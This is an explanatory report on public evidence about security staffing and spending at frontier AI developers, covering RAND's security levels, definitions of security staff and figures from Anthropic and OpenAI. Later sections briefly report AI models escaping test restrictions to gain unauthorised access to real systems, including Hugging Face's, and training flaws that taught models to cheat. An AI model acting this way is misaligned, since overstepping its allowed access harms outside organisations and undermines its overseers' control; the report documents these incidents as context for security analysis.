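# Public evidence on security headcount and spending at frontier AI developers

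## What is being measured, and why is so little of it public?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known Western examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Each holds assets that foreign governments, criminals and rivals have reason to steal, and each employs people to protect them. No developer appears to publish a full account of how many security staff it has or how much it spends on security, so any estimate has to come from partial evidence such as job postings, company statements and stock-market filings.

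### What a developer has to protect

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the asset that gets the most attention. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND explains that building a comparable model from scratch takes data, expertise and thousands of processor-years of computing. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the running cost for models of that generation at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

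Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a defender can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but an employee can reveal a method in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this problem with the help of 20 experts. Their top concern was consistently human intelligence gathering, through bribes, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much at conferences. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

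Security also covers customer data, staff and premises. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) mentions a spear-phishing campaign (deceptive messages aimed at chosen people) against the company's own employees, and physical safeguards for its new data centres. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, described the digital systems a developer runs: staff laptops, email and chat, machines that collect training data, training clusters, a code repository, and the services that customers use. All of these depend on software that outsiders wrote. Somebody has to protect each part, and that person may not be on the security team.

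### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories by the resources behind them, and pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop operations in the third category. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, come to this:

| Level | Operations the system can probably stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
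|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
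| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The team sizes measure equivalent capability. RAND describes an operation in the fourth category as "roughly less capable than or comparable to" 100 such people working for a year, but doesn't claim that any real team has 100 members. The budgets also exclude whatever the attacker built beforehand. Ten million dollars is $100,000 for each of 100 people, which would barely cover salaries in many countries. The figure makes sense only because a state already has the tools, intercepted cables and legal cover. Insiders fit the third row awkwardly, since a disgruntled researcher has little money but plenty of access. RAND groups them with the syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

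Even the top level, SL5, does not guarantee security. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, which is weaker than the "can likely thwart" it uses for the other four levels. Levels apply to individual systems, so one company can have several. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that pursues level 4 for its weights while keeping its training methods at level 2. Saying that a company "is at SL3" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which assets they mean.

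The table is not a staffing guide, because stopping 1,000 attackers doesn't necessarily take about 1,000 defenders. Defenders have to consider all 38 kinds of attack on weights in RAND's 2024 list, which fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software to armed break-ins, since an attacker needs only one route that works. This increases the number of defenders needed, but defenders can also remove some routes altogether. A rule that weights stay on servers and never on laptops prevents a whole class of attacks and requires few extra people.

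### Headcount, share and spending

Three quantities get mixed up in discussions of how seriously a developer takes security.

Security headcount is the number of people whose main job is protecting the developer's systems, models, data, staff and premises. Companies and researchers differ on whom they count, so a headcount means little without its definition. Security share is that number divided by the company's total headcount on the same date. Security spending is what the company pays for protection over a period, including salaries, software, contractors, guards, specialised hardware and buildings.

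Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 50 of them (5%) in security. Over two years, the firm triples to 3,000 employees and the security team doubles to 100, so security's share of headcount falls to 3.3%. In general, if the security team grows by a factor of *h* and the company by a factor of *n*, the share is multiplied by *h*/*n*, which here is two thirds. A press release saying the team had doubled and a critic's complaint that its share had shrunk would both be accurate.

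Whether security staff's share of all employees or their absolute number matters more depends on the work. Each new employee adds a laptop, a set of passwords and a person whom attackers could deceive or bribe, so the share is informative for the part of security work that grows with the company. Guarding the servers that hold the model weights takes roughly the same team whether the company has 1,000 employees or 3,000, so the absolute number is the better guide for that work.

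Security spending can change while headcount and share stay the same. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for outsiders who report a serious security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. It had also hired a specialist firm, SpecterOps, to run simulated attacks on its systems, and had funded 28 outside research projects in two years. None of these measures adds a security employee. The same announcement described AI agents that help detect and respond to attacks, and where software takes over such work, security capacity can grow without hiring. Conversely, a company that turns contractors into employees raises its headcount but may spend no more than before. If a company moves engineers from other work to security for three months, more security work gets done, but permanent headcount, share and total payroll don't change.

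### Inputs, controls and outcomes

Security headcount and spending are inputs. Companies use them to build and enforce controls such as encryption, access rules, locked rooms and background checks. The outcome people care about is whether attacks fail.

RAND's scale defines each security level by an outcome (which attackers fail) and gives a benchmark list of controls for it, but it is vague about inputs such as staffing. The staffing entry for SL2 is "constant availability of qualified personnel", and the entry for SL3 adds more capacity and experience with state-grade attackers. If constant availability means having one person on duty at all times, covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. On-call arrangements could reduce that number, and nothing in the text implies a larger one. So even an exact headcount would not show which security level a developer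 has reached.

Headcount and spending only loosely indicate which controls a company has, because controls differ so much in price. Multifactor login is cheap, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fifth level for training methods includes expensive measures such as isolated and shielded facilities, separate supply chains and on-site living quarters. Two companies with equal budgets could buy very different protection, depending on which controls they chose and how well they built them.

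Security controls are also only loosely linked to outcomes. RAND points out that organisations that invest heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have still suffered severe breaches. Outcomes are hard to observe, too. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish made a similar argument from leaked US National Security Agency records, in which most of the names on target lists never appear in public reports of breaches. A developer with no known theft may have excellent defences, or it may have lost its weights without noticing.

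Most of the public evidence on developers concerns inputs, with some on controls and very little on outcomes. This makes it more useful for doubting a high security level than for confirming one. A very small team is decent evidence against a high level, since people have to run the controls, but a large team is only weak evidence for it.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures directly | Type |
|---|---|---|
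| Company statements | A figure or description the company chose to release, on its own definition | Mostly inputs |
| Job postings | Positions open on a given day | Inputs |
| Professional profiles | People who describe themselves as security employees | Inputs |
| Stock-market filings | Costs in broad categories, and risks the company describes | Inputs |
| Safety frameworks | Protections promised once models reach stated capabilities | Controls |
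| Appointments | That a post exists, and who holds it | Inputs |
| Certifications | An auditor's finding on defined controls within a stated scope | Controls |
| Government authorizations | Permission for agencies to use a named service at a given data sensitivity | Controls |
| Former employees' accounts | What one person saw before leaving | Inputs and controls |
| Outside assessments | Experts' judgement of a developer's defences | Controls |
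| Reported incidents | Attacks or leaks that somebody detected and disclosed | Outcomes |

### Why developers say so little

Developers rarely explain why they withhold these figures, so most of the reasons below are inference.

The best-supported reason for secrecy is that attackers could use the information. RAND, which interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, accepts that developers hold a good deal of context they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". But it was writing about threat models and security strategies, and the argument is weaker for a company-wide total. Knowing how many people monitor the alarms overnight, or which office has no guard, would help an intruder much more than knowing that the company employs 150 security staff, particularly as an intruder can already learn a fair amount from job advertisements.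 RAND also warns that a purely internal process is a problem when a failure would hurt more than the company's own finances, and argues that policymakers need to understand how security measures translate into actual security.

In practice, even the security level a developer has reached stays private. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker prefaces an estimate by saying that "this is of course not publicly stated anywhere".

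Competitors could also use figures on a security team's size, structure and pay to decide whom to recruit and what to offer. Publishing a low figure could lose a developer sales to banks or government agencies, so companies with small teams have an extra reason not to publish. Companies with large teams mostly don't publish their figures either, so readers can infer little about a team's size from a developer's silence alone.

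Private ownership used to explain much of the lack of public data, because private companies publish few accounts, but it explains less after 2026. SpaceX, which according to ArcaMax includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a public registration statement for a share sale. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially in June and had made no final decision on timing, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A listing reveals less when the developer is part of a larger group. Alphabet, Google's parent, has published accounts for years, but they cover search, advertising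 and cloud computing along with AI research, and SpaceX's also cover rockets and satellites.

The last reason, which would apply even to a company that wanted to be open, is that security costs are spread across many budgets. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes guarded data centres, sweeps of the premises for hidden devices, careful hardware purchasing, an insider-threat programme, models that can detect hostile inputs, and an elite outside team to attack the company's own systems. An ordinary firm would charge these to its budgets for facilities, procurement, human resources, research and outside services, and only some of them to a security department. Published accounts combine costs further, typically into research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. A company may therefore have no total for security spending, and to produce one it would first have to decide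 which people and purchases to count.

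## Who counts as security staff at an AI developer?

Companies have no standard rule for which employees to count as security staff. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Definitions Report* (2024), written by contractors for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US statistical agency, reviewed government, industry and foreign classifications and found no comprehensive definition of the cybersecurity workforce in the United States. Security staff are harder to count at AI developers than at most companies, because AI developers also employ people to stop customers from misusing their models, and those people may also have "threat" or "security" in their job titles.

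### What the teams do

Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for job candidates, describes the company's security teams in detail. The guide is not on Anthropic's own website, but it is probably genuine because some of its wording matches *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform Infrastructure*, a posting on Anthropic's careers pages. For OpenAI, individual job postings give similar but less complete information.

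Detection and response staff watch for intruders and deal with the ones they find. At Anthropic, one team builds the systems that collect and search records of activity on the company's computers, and another handles incidents, from outside attacks to insider threats. OpenAI's posting for the manager of this work, *Global Detection and Response Lead*, mentions "several small teams of senior engineers" but gives no number.

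Infrastructure security covers the machines on which models train and run. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes a single team that covers everything from firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) to the storage that holds model weights. Anthropic divides roughly the same work among separate teams for cloud and cluster controls, operating systems, and hardware. Its hardware security engineers work on making servers start only approved software and provide cryptographic proof of their state. Headcounts for "infrastructure security" at the two companies would therefore cover different jobs.

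Anthropic's Identity and Secrets team controls who can reach model weights, customer data and training data, and manages the keys and passwords that programs use. It also handles access for AI agents that work on their own for hours. Other Anthropic teams review software designs for weaknesses, run the programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and check code for tampering before it is deployed. The Secure Frameworks team builds shared components so that other engineers can write safe code without becoming security experts.

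Insider-threat investigators look for employees who abuse their access or steal intellectual property. At OpenAI, they work closely with human resources, lawyers and other investigative teams, according to the job advert *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*. OpenAI has also advertised for someone to investigate leaks, theft and tampering involving unreleased products and hardware. That job is partly digital and partly physical, because the investigator would combine computer logs with door records, shipping data and suppliers' paperwork (*Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*).

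Compliance staff show auditors and customers that the required controls exist. Anthropic's guide lists both compliance and "IT & Corporate" among the pillars of its security organisation. OpenAI names IT as a group that its detection and response lead will work with, which suggests that IT is separate from security there. A technician who sets up laptops might therefore count as security staff at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

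A department called Corporate Security mainly handles physical security at OpenAI, and it employs site managers and bodyguards for executives. But department names are not a reliable guide to who does this work. OpenAI lists its *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* under Corporate Security and its *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* under Security, although both jobs involve physically protecting data centres.

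Safeguards staff protect the public from misuse of a model, while all the teams above protect the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was recruiting enforcement analysts for nuclear and radiological harms, chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud. For this non-coding work, Anthropic wanted real-world expertise in fields like biology and explosives.

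"Threat intelligence" can refer to at least three jobs. In a job posting for its detection and response team, Anthropic describes people who study the states and criminals likely to attack the company. Other threat analysts at AI developers study customers who use a model for fraud or hacking, which is safeguards work. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* assesses violent or disruptive people who might endanger executives, employees or offices.

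"Red team" is ambiguous in the same way. The specialists OpenAI hired from SpecterOps attack OpenAI's own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tests what AI models can do and prototypes defences against the risks it finds. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), written by a member of the team, lists questions such as whether models can design bioweapons, build a business or fly drones. Heaton placed the team in both the policy and research organisations, and a 2026 recruitment notice from Anthropic lists it under Policy. The team's findings may help Anthropic's defenders, but protecting Anthropic is not its main job.

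### Three nested definitions

These functions differ in whether they protect the developer or other people, and in how much of a person's job they take up. These two differences give three definitions of security staff, each of which includes everyone in the one before it.

- **Core headcount** covers only employees whose main job is protecting the developer itself.
- **Extended headcount** adds security-adjacent staff, meaning people in other teams for whom protecting the company is a regular and substantial part of the job. Examples are the administrators who manage accounts and laptops, privacy staff, and engineers who run access controls on training clusters.
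- **Broad headcount** adds everyone else whose work carries a security label although it mainly protects other people. This brings in safeguards staff, analysts of misuse, teams that test models for dangerous abilities, and teams that build security products.

The table shows where each function enters and lists the closest roles in the NICE framework, the standard US classification of cybersecurity work. The matches are approximate.

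| Function | Enters at | Closest NICE work role |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and response | Core | Defensive Cybersecurity; Incident Response |
| Infrastructure and hardware security | Core | Infrastructure Support; Secure Systems Development |
| Identity and access | Core | Partly Systems Administration |
| Application and developer security | Core | Software Security Assessment |
| Insider-threat investigation | Core | Insider Threat Analysis |
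| Security compliance | Core | Security Control Assessment |
| Intelligence on the company's attackers | Core | Threat Analysis |
| Red team that attacks the company's own systems | Core | Vulnerability Analysis |
| Physical and executive protection by employees | Core | None |
| IT support, network and database administration | Extended | Technical Support; Network Operations; Database Administration |
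| Privacy | Extended | Privacy Compliance |
| Safeguards and intelligence on misuse | Broad | None |
| Red team that tests models | Broad | None |
| Building security products for customers | Broad | Secure Software Development |

### How this compares with the NICE framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE framework. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes work through statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, which users can group into roles. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025) had 41 roles in five categories, after NIST removed two categories that covered military and intelligence operations. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a role for risks in the technology supply chain.

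NICE is both too narrow and too broad for counting security staff at an AI developer. It covers only cybersecurity, so it has no role for guards or bodyguards. It also has none for people who stop customers misusing a model. Yet it includes much ordinary technical work. SFIA's *USA National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE)*, a guide to the roles from the organisation behind an international skills framework, gives "Software Engineer" and "Full Stack Developer" as example titles for secure software development, and "Help Desk Specialist" for technical support. A researcher who matched an AI developer's staff to these titles would count a large share of its engineers as security staff.

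NIST doesn't intend the framework as a headcount definition. Petersen and colleagues wrote that its roles do not apply only to people "fully embedded in the cybersecurity domain". NCSES criticises the framework for not showing how central security is to a position, which makes it difficult to tell a full-time defender from someone with a few security duties. To fix this, NCSES proposed its own layers. The core layer contains cybersecurity occupations plus anyone for whom security is a primary or secondary activity, such as a database architect or a lawyer who works on cybersecurity law. People with smaller explicit security duties are "involved", and those whose work merely has security implications are "adjacent". NCSES's core therefore includes some people whom this report counts only in its extended headcount. NCSES concedes that the boundaries are blurry, and it sets no firm threshold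 for the share of working time that qualifies.

Other classifications differ at least as much. The European Union's has 12 roles and the United Kingdom's has 16 specialisms, according to NCSES, and both are closer to recognisable security jobs. The US defence department's version has 74 roles and covers everyone who builds, secures, operates or defends the relevant systems, according to DoD's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. CyberSeek, a widely cited source of US labour-market data, counts both dedicated security professionals and IT staff with significant security duties, according to CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience*. A developer's core headcount is not comparable with national or industry figures that use these wider definitions.

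### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 120 are core security staff. Another 80 do security-adjacent work in IT, infrastructure and privacy, and 280 work on safeguards, intelligence about misuse, and model red-teaming.

| Definition | People | Security share |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 120 | 3% |
| Extended | 120 + 80 = 200 | 5% |
| Broad | 120 + 80 + 280 = 480 | 12% |

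The definition alone makes a fourfold difference, enough to hide most real differences between companies. A rival of the same size with 240 core staff, twice as many as the first company, would look half as committed if it published its core share (6%) and the first company published its broad share (12%).

Definitions also affect trends. Suppose that over the next year the 280 become 400, raising the company's total to 4,120, and nothing else changes. Broad headcount grows by 25%, from 480 to 600, and its share rises from 12% to about 14.6%. Core headcount stays the same, and its share falls to 2.9%. The company could truthfully say that its security organisation grew by a quarter, even though it had added nobody to protect the weights.

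### Hard cases

**Contractors and guards.** OpenAI's job posting *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View* sought someone to lead armed and unarmed security teams managed by an outside vendor. A headcount may therefore include one such manager but leave out dozens of guards. A post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 full-time people, so if the invented developer has ten such posts, it needs 42 guards. Including them raises its security headcount from 120 to 162, and if the company's total also includes them, the security share rises from 3% to 4%.

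It is better to limit security headcount to employees, count contractors' fees as security spending, and give contractor numbers separately where they exist. AI developers rarely publish contractor numbers, and a company's total headcount normally leaves contractors out, so adding them only to the security side would inflate security's share of staff. There is still a reasonable argument for including contractors, since a contracted guard stops an intruder as well as an employed one. *Cyber Workforce* (2025), from the US government's audit office, GAO, counts both employees and contractors in the federal cyber workforce.

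Under this rule, headcount jumps when a company brings guards in-house, as OpenAI may partly be doing. In December 2025 it advertised for a manager to run executive protection and help set up its own state-licensed security entity (*Qualified Security Manager*, 2025).

AI developers that rent computers from cloud providers also rely on those providers' staff for some of their security. Anthropic's guide names Google's and Amazon's clouds as part of Anthropic's technology, and the guards and engineers who protect those data centres work for Google and Amazon. They don't belong in Anthropic's headcount, partly because they serve many customers and outsiders can't tell what fraction of them to assign to Anthropic. Their cost is included in Anthropic's cloud bill.

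Headcount comparisons between Google and a developer that rents data centre capacity will therefore be skewed. A guard employed at a Google data centre adds to Google's core headcount even if the guard protects machines that Anthropic uses. A developer that starts building its own data centres may need more security staff just to replace the protection its landlord used to provide.

People who build security products for customers count only in the broad headcount. If the developer also uses a product on its own systems, the employees who run it there count as core staff, but the product's designers and salespeople do not.

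Suppose 1,000 engineers at the invented developer each spend a tenth of their time on security, for example by reviewing code for flaws. Their work is equivalent to that of 100 full-time people, which would nearly double the core figure of 120. Counting each engineer as a whole person would inflate core headcount to 1,120, or 28% of the company, but leaving them out misses real work. Full-time equivalents are the sensible unit, but calculating them requires records of how engineers spend their time. Outsiders don't have those records, so all three counts exclude these engineers.

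People on temporary loan to security, as in Anthropic's 2026 reassignment, also stay out of the count.

**AI agents.** Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models for security. Anthropic's detection engineers build tools around Claude, and OpenAI wants its detection and response lead to resist top-tier attackers by "maximally embracing our own models". An agent might sort alerts that an analyst would otherwise have read, which could be a reason to count it as a fraction of an employee.

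There is no stable way to count AI agents as security staff. A company can run one copy of an agent for a month or a thousand copies for ten minutes, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the amount of work. Agents also create security work. OpenAI expects one of its managers to plan how to detect and respond to problems with agents operating across its infrastructure, and Anthropic's identity team is adapting its access systems for them. Headcount therefore excludes agents but includes the people who build and supervise them for security, and the computing that agents use counts as spending. Because agents can do security work without adding to headcount, a fall in security's share of staff is weaker evidence of neglect than it was a few years ago, when a smaller team more clearly meant less work done.

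### Narrow or broad?

The main argument for a narrow definition is relevance. If the question is whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's weights, the relevant staff are those who would have to stop the theft, not an explosives expert who reviews suspicious conversations. A narrow count is also harder to inflate, because a developer under pressure over its security share could raise a broad count immediately by moving its safeguards staff into the security department.

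Supporters of a broader definition can argue that good security often depends on all staff, not only specialists. NCSES notes that organisations are integrating cybersecurity more closely into technology teams instead of leaving it to an isolated group. Anthropic's Secure Frameworks team similarly aims to let other engineers work securely without specialist knowledge. If it succeeds, Anthropic may need fewer specialists for the same protection. A count of specialists alone would then make Anthropic look worse than a company whose engineers work less securely and which hires more specialists to fix the resulting problems.

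Theft and misuse can also overlap. A customer who sends a model huge numbers of questions to train an imitation breaks the terms of use and takes something valuable, and the staff who notice may well work on safeguards.

Shared responsibility for security is a good reason to look at extended headcount alongside core headcount. It gives little reason to use broad headcount, because most of the people that figure adds protect someone other than the developer. The overlap between security and misuse would justify counting some safeguards staff, probably a minority, but public sources rarely distinguish them from the rest. Broad headcount is the right measure of how many people a developer employs to prevent harm of any kind.

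From here on, "security headcount" means core headcount unless otherwise stated, and security share is calculated from it. Core headcount includes employed guards and bodyguards. Many sources cover only digital security, so figures that exclude physical protection are labelled "cybersecurity only". Extended headcount is used as a higher estimate where there is evidence on adjacent staff. Figures that include safeguards staff or model red teams are classed as broad, and if a company gives a number without defining it, the definition is treated as unknown.

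## What have developers said about how many people work on security?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on people working on security, but neither appears to have published a core security headcount. In 2024, Anthropic gave the share of its staff working on security. It has also given the planned size of one small team and the number of engineers it temporarily moved to security work in 2026. OpenAI gave the number of people who took part in a security sprint, a period in which staff drop other work to find and fix weaknesses.

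Almost all of these two companies' business is AI models, so their statements are easier to interpret than a larger group's would be. A company-wide security figure from Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI's parent, SpaceX, would also include people who protect its other businesses. It would be difficult to count only the staff who protect its AI models, because many of them protect systems that the models share with those other businesses.

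### Anthropic's 8%

In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that "around 8% of all Anthropic employees are now working on security-adjacent areas" in published reflections on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had adopted the previous September. It expected the proportion to grow as models became more valuable to attackers.

Anthropic didn't define "security-adjacent areas". The most natural reading is the security team plus people elsewhere who were helping it, which is close to extended headcount. Taken literally, the phrase would leave out the security team, but that is unlikely because Anthropic gave the 8% figure to show how much effort its growing security programme had required. The figure could also include safeguards staff, since the protections Anthropic was preparing covered both theft and misuse of models. However, Anthropic discussed misuse separately, and the figure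 comes from a passage about defending against intruders.

Anthropic's description of the work fits this reading. The company considered the compromise of an insider's device its biggest risk, so it was introducing temporary access rights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It said the new protections would change every aspect of employees' daily workflows, and that the security team had spent a lot of time working with other teams, especially researchers. An engineer who rebuilt research tools around the new rules would have been doing security-adjacent work without belonging to the security team.

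If the 8% does include the security team, then at most about 8% of Anthropic's employees had protecting the company as their main job in May 2024, and probably a good deal fewer. The statement doesn't establish a minimum, partly because "working on" could include people who spent one day a week on security. Converting the percentage to a number of people would also require the company's total headcount on the same date, since 8% is 40 people at a company of 500 and 80 at a company of 1,000.

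The 8% figure is now two and a half years old. It describes Anthropic's preparations to stop attackers without state backing, and the company said the planned protections would not be enough against states. Anthropic gave no updated share when it described its security work at length in August 2026, so the 8% is a poor guide to the company today.

Anthropic has also given a planned size for one small part of its permanent security staff. In an undated advert for a Head of Security Risk, it said the person hired would build "a team of 4–6 risk engineers" to collect, rank and measure security risks across the company. These engineers would count as core staff. The job reports to a Head of Security Risk & Compliance, so the team is within one branch of the security organisation, and its planned size doesn't show how large the other teams are.

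### The 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026, reports that its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences in early April. This effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older methods of controlling and monitoring access were not built for. Engineers were adding infrastructure so quickly that security could no longer work at a fixed capacity.

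The company "temporarily reassigned" roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". Researchers also moved from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards successful behaviour) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

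Much of the effort went into rebuilding existing systems. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which programs run, and extended monitoring of its machines.

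Anthropic temporarily moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but didn't say how many went to each. Saying that it "moved 150 engineers to security" would leave out that the move was temporary and could greatly overstate the number who went to security. Much reliability work keeps services running and is unrelated to intruders. Anthropic also moved researchers without saying how many, so the total number of people reassigned was more than 150.

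The reassignment was not a response to the incidents described at the start of the same post, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed the first of these incidents on July 30, after most of the reassigned teams had met their exit criteria. It said that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents disclosed that day, which took place in an outside organisation's test environment. Afterwards it added new protections, including software that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, and promised to redouble its work on cybersecurity, but it gave no staffing figures for either.

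In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month so that staff could fix flaws that taught models to cheat. This was separate from the reassignment, though it also took people away from their usual work. The aim was better-behaved models, and Anthropic didn't say whether any of the 150 took part.

The 150 engineers don't count toward Anthropic's security headcount because they were transferred temporarily. Any who later moved to security permanently would count from the date of that move, but Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone did.

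### OpenAI's sprint with more than 250 people

OpenAI reported in *The defender’s window is closing* that it "mobilized 250+ people" for an internal "code red". It brought together its Security, Applied (product) and Research groups to examine hundreds of systems, and told staff that the work came before everything except critical business operations. The post is undated but must be later than July 2026, because it links to accounts of that month's Hugging Face incident.

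The 250 people who took part in the sprint included product and research staff as well as members of the security team. The figure is therefore not the size of the permanent security team, and adding it to that team's headcount would count some people twice. The team could have more than 250 members, because some security staff may have stayed on their normal duties during the sprint.

AI agents did a large part of the work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped list the company's systems and sort the reported weaknesses by severity. Agents also identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and wrote all of the fixes. People set boundaries, dealt with unusual cases and reviewed important changes. At first they also worked out which team was responsible for each weakness, but OpenAI later automated most of this, and teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority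 problems on the first day.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose impressive numbers, since it ends the post by inviting other companies to apply for its cybersecurity models and use its security software. It left out figures that would help outsiders judge the effort, including how long the sprint lasted, how many serious problems it found in total, and how many of the 250 worked on it full-time.

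The two companies' headcounts don't show which made the larger effort without the length of OpenAI's sprint. If all 150 Anthropic engineers stayed in their temporary jobs for ten weeks, roughly the time from early April to mid-June, they would have put in 1,500 person-weeks. OpenAI's 250 people would have put in 500 person-weeks if they worked full-time for two weeks, and would have needed six weeks to match Anthropic's total. An unknown part of Anthropic's total went to reliability and privacy rather than security.

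The table lists what is missing from each figure. Only the 8% and the planned team of 4–6 describe anything like normal staffing.

| Figure | Date | People counted | Closest definition | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 8% of Anthropic's employees | May 2024 | Those working in "security-adjacent areas" | Probably extended headcount | Total headcount, and how many were core staff |
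| 4–6 risk engineers at Anthropic | Undated | Planned members of one team | Core headcount | Whether Anthropic filled the jobs, and the size of other teams |
| Roughly 150 Anthropic product engineers | Effort began in April 2026 | Temporary transfers to security, reliability and privacy | None | The split between the three, and how long each person stayed |
| More than 250 people at OpenAI | Undated | Participants in a sprint, including security staff | None | The length of the sprint, and how many were permanent security staff |

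### What OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got around their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with many technical commitments but said much less about who would carry them out.

The most direct statement about staff is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026). The company wrote that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but did not say how many or for how long. Alignment work is meant to make models behave as intended, so this group, like Anthropic's 150, mixes security with other work. Some of these people may also have been among the 250 in the sprint, so adding the two groups could count them twice.

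OpenAI was more specific about delays and computing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days earlier, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company mentioned "substantial engineering work" without saying how many engineers did it. It estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Only some of the cost of that monitoring would count as security spending, because the monitors look for behaviour that threatens other people as well as for data theft and unauthorised access.

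Some of the promises require people to be available but don't require new hires. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a system that can page staff at any hour when a model appears to cross a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If each team, for example, kept one person on call and rotated the duty among six people, eighteen people would take part, but all of them could be existing employees who do other work between alarms. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

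In updates to its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had been working with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response. On November 2, OpenAI announced plans for another internal sprint, this time with researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm. A count of participants in that sprint could therefore include people OpenAI doesn't employ.

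OpenAI also expects its own models to do more of the work. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems. A human red team would otherwise have to do this, and could not repeat it as often. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that AI assesses almost all the company's security alerts before a person gets involved. He described OpenAI as "investing significantly" in its defences, but gave no headcount or budget.

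OpenAI could therefore keep most of its technical promises without making its security team much larger. It is hard to give much weight to the claim that it redirected staff, because that would be true whether it moved ten people or several hundred.

### Does a surge mean commitment or a thin team?

Anthropic delayed most new features while competing with OpenAI and Google for customers, and it took researchers away from training its next models. This is fairly good evidence that managers took the threat seriously, because they could have just promised to do better, which would have disrupted almost nothing. The exit criteria also reflect well on Anthropic, assuming they were as strict as it said, because each team had to finish the required work before returning, however long that took.

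The same facts suggest that the permanent team could not have done the work quickly enough alone. Anthropic came close to saying this when it wrote that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". With plenty of spare security staff, it would have had less reason to interrupt its product teams.

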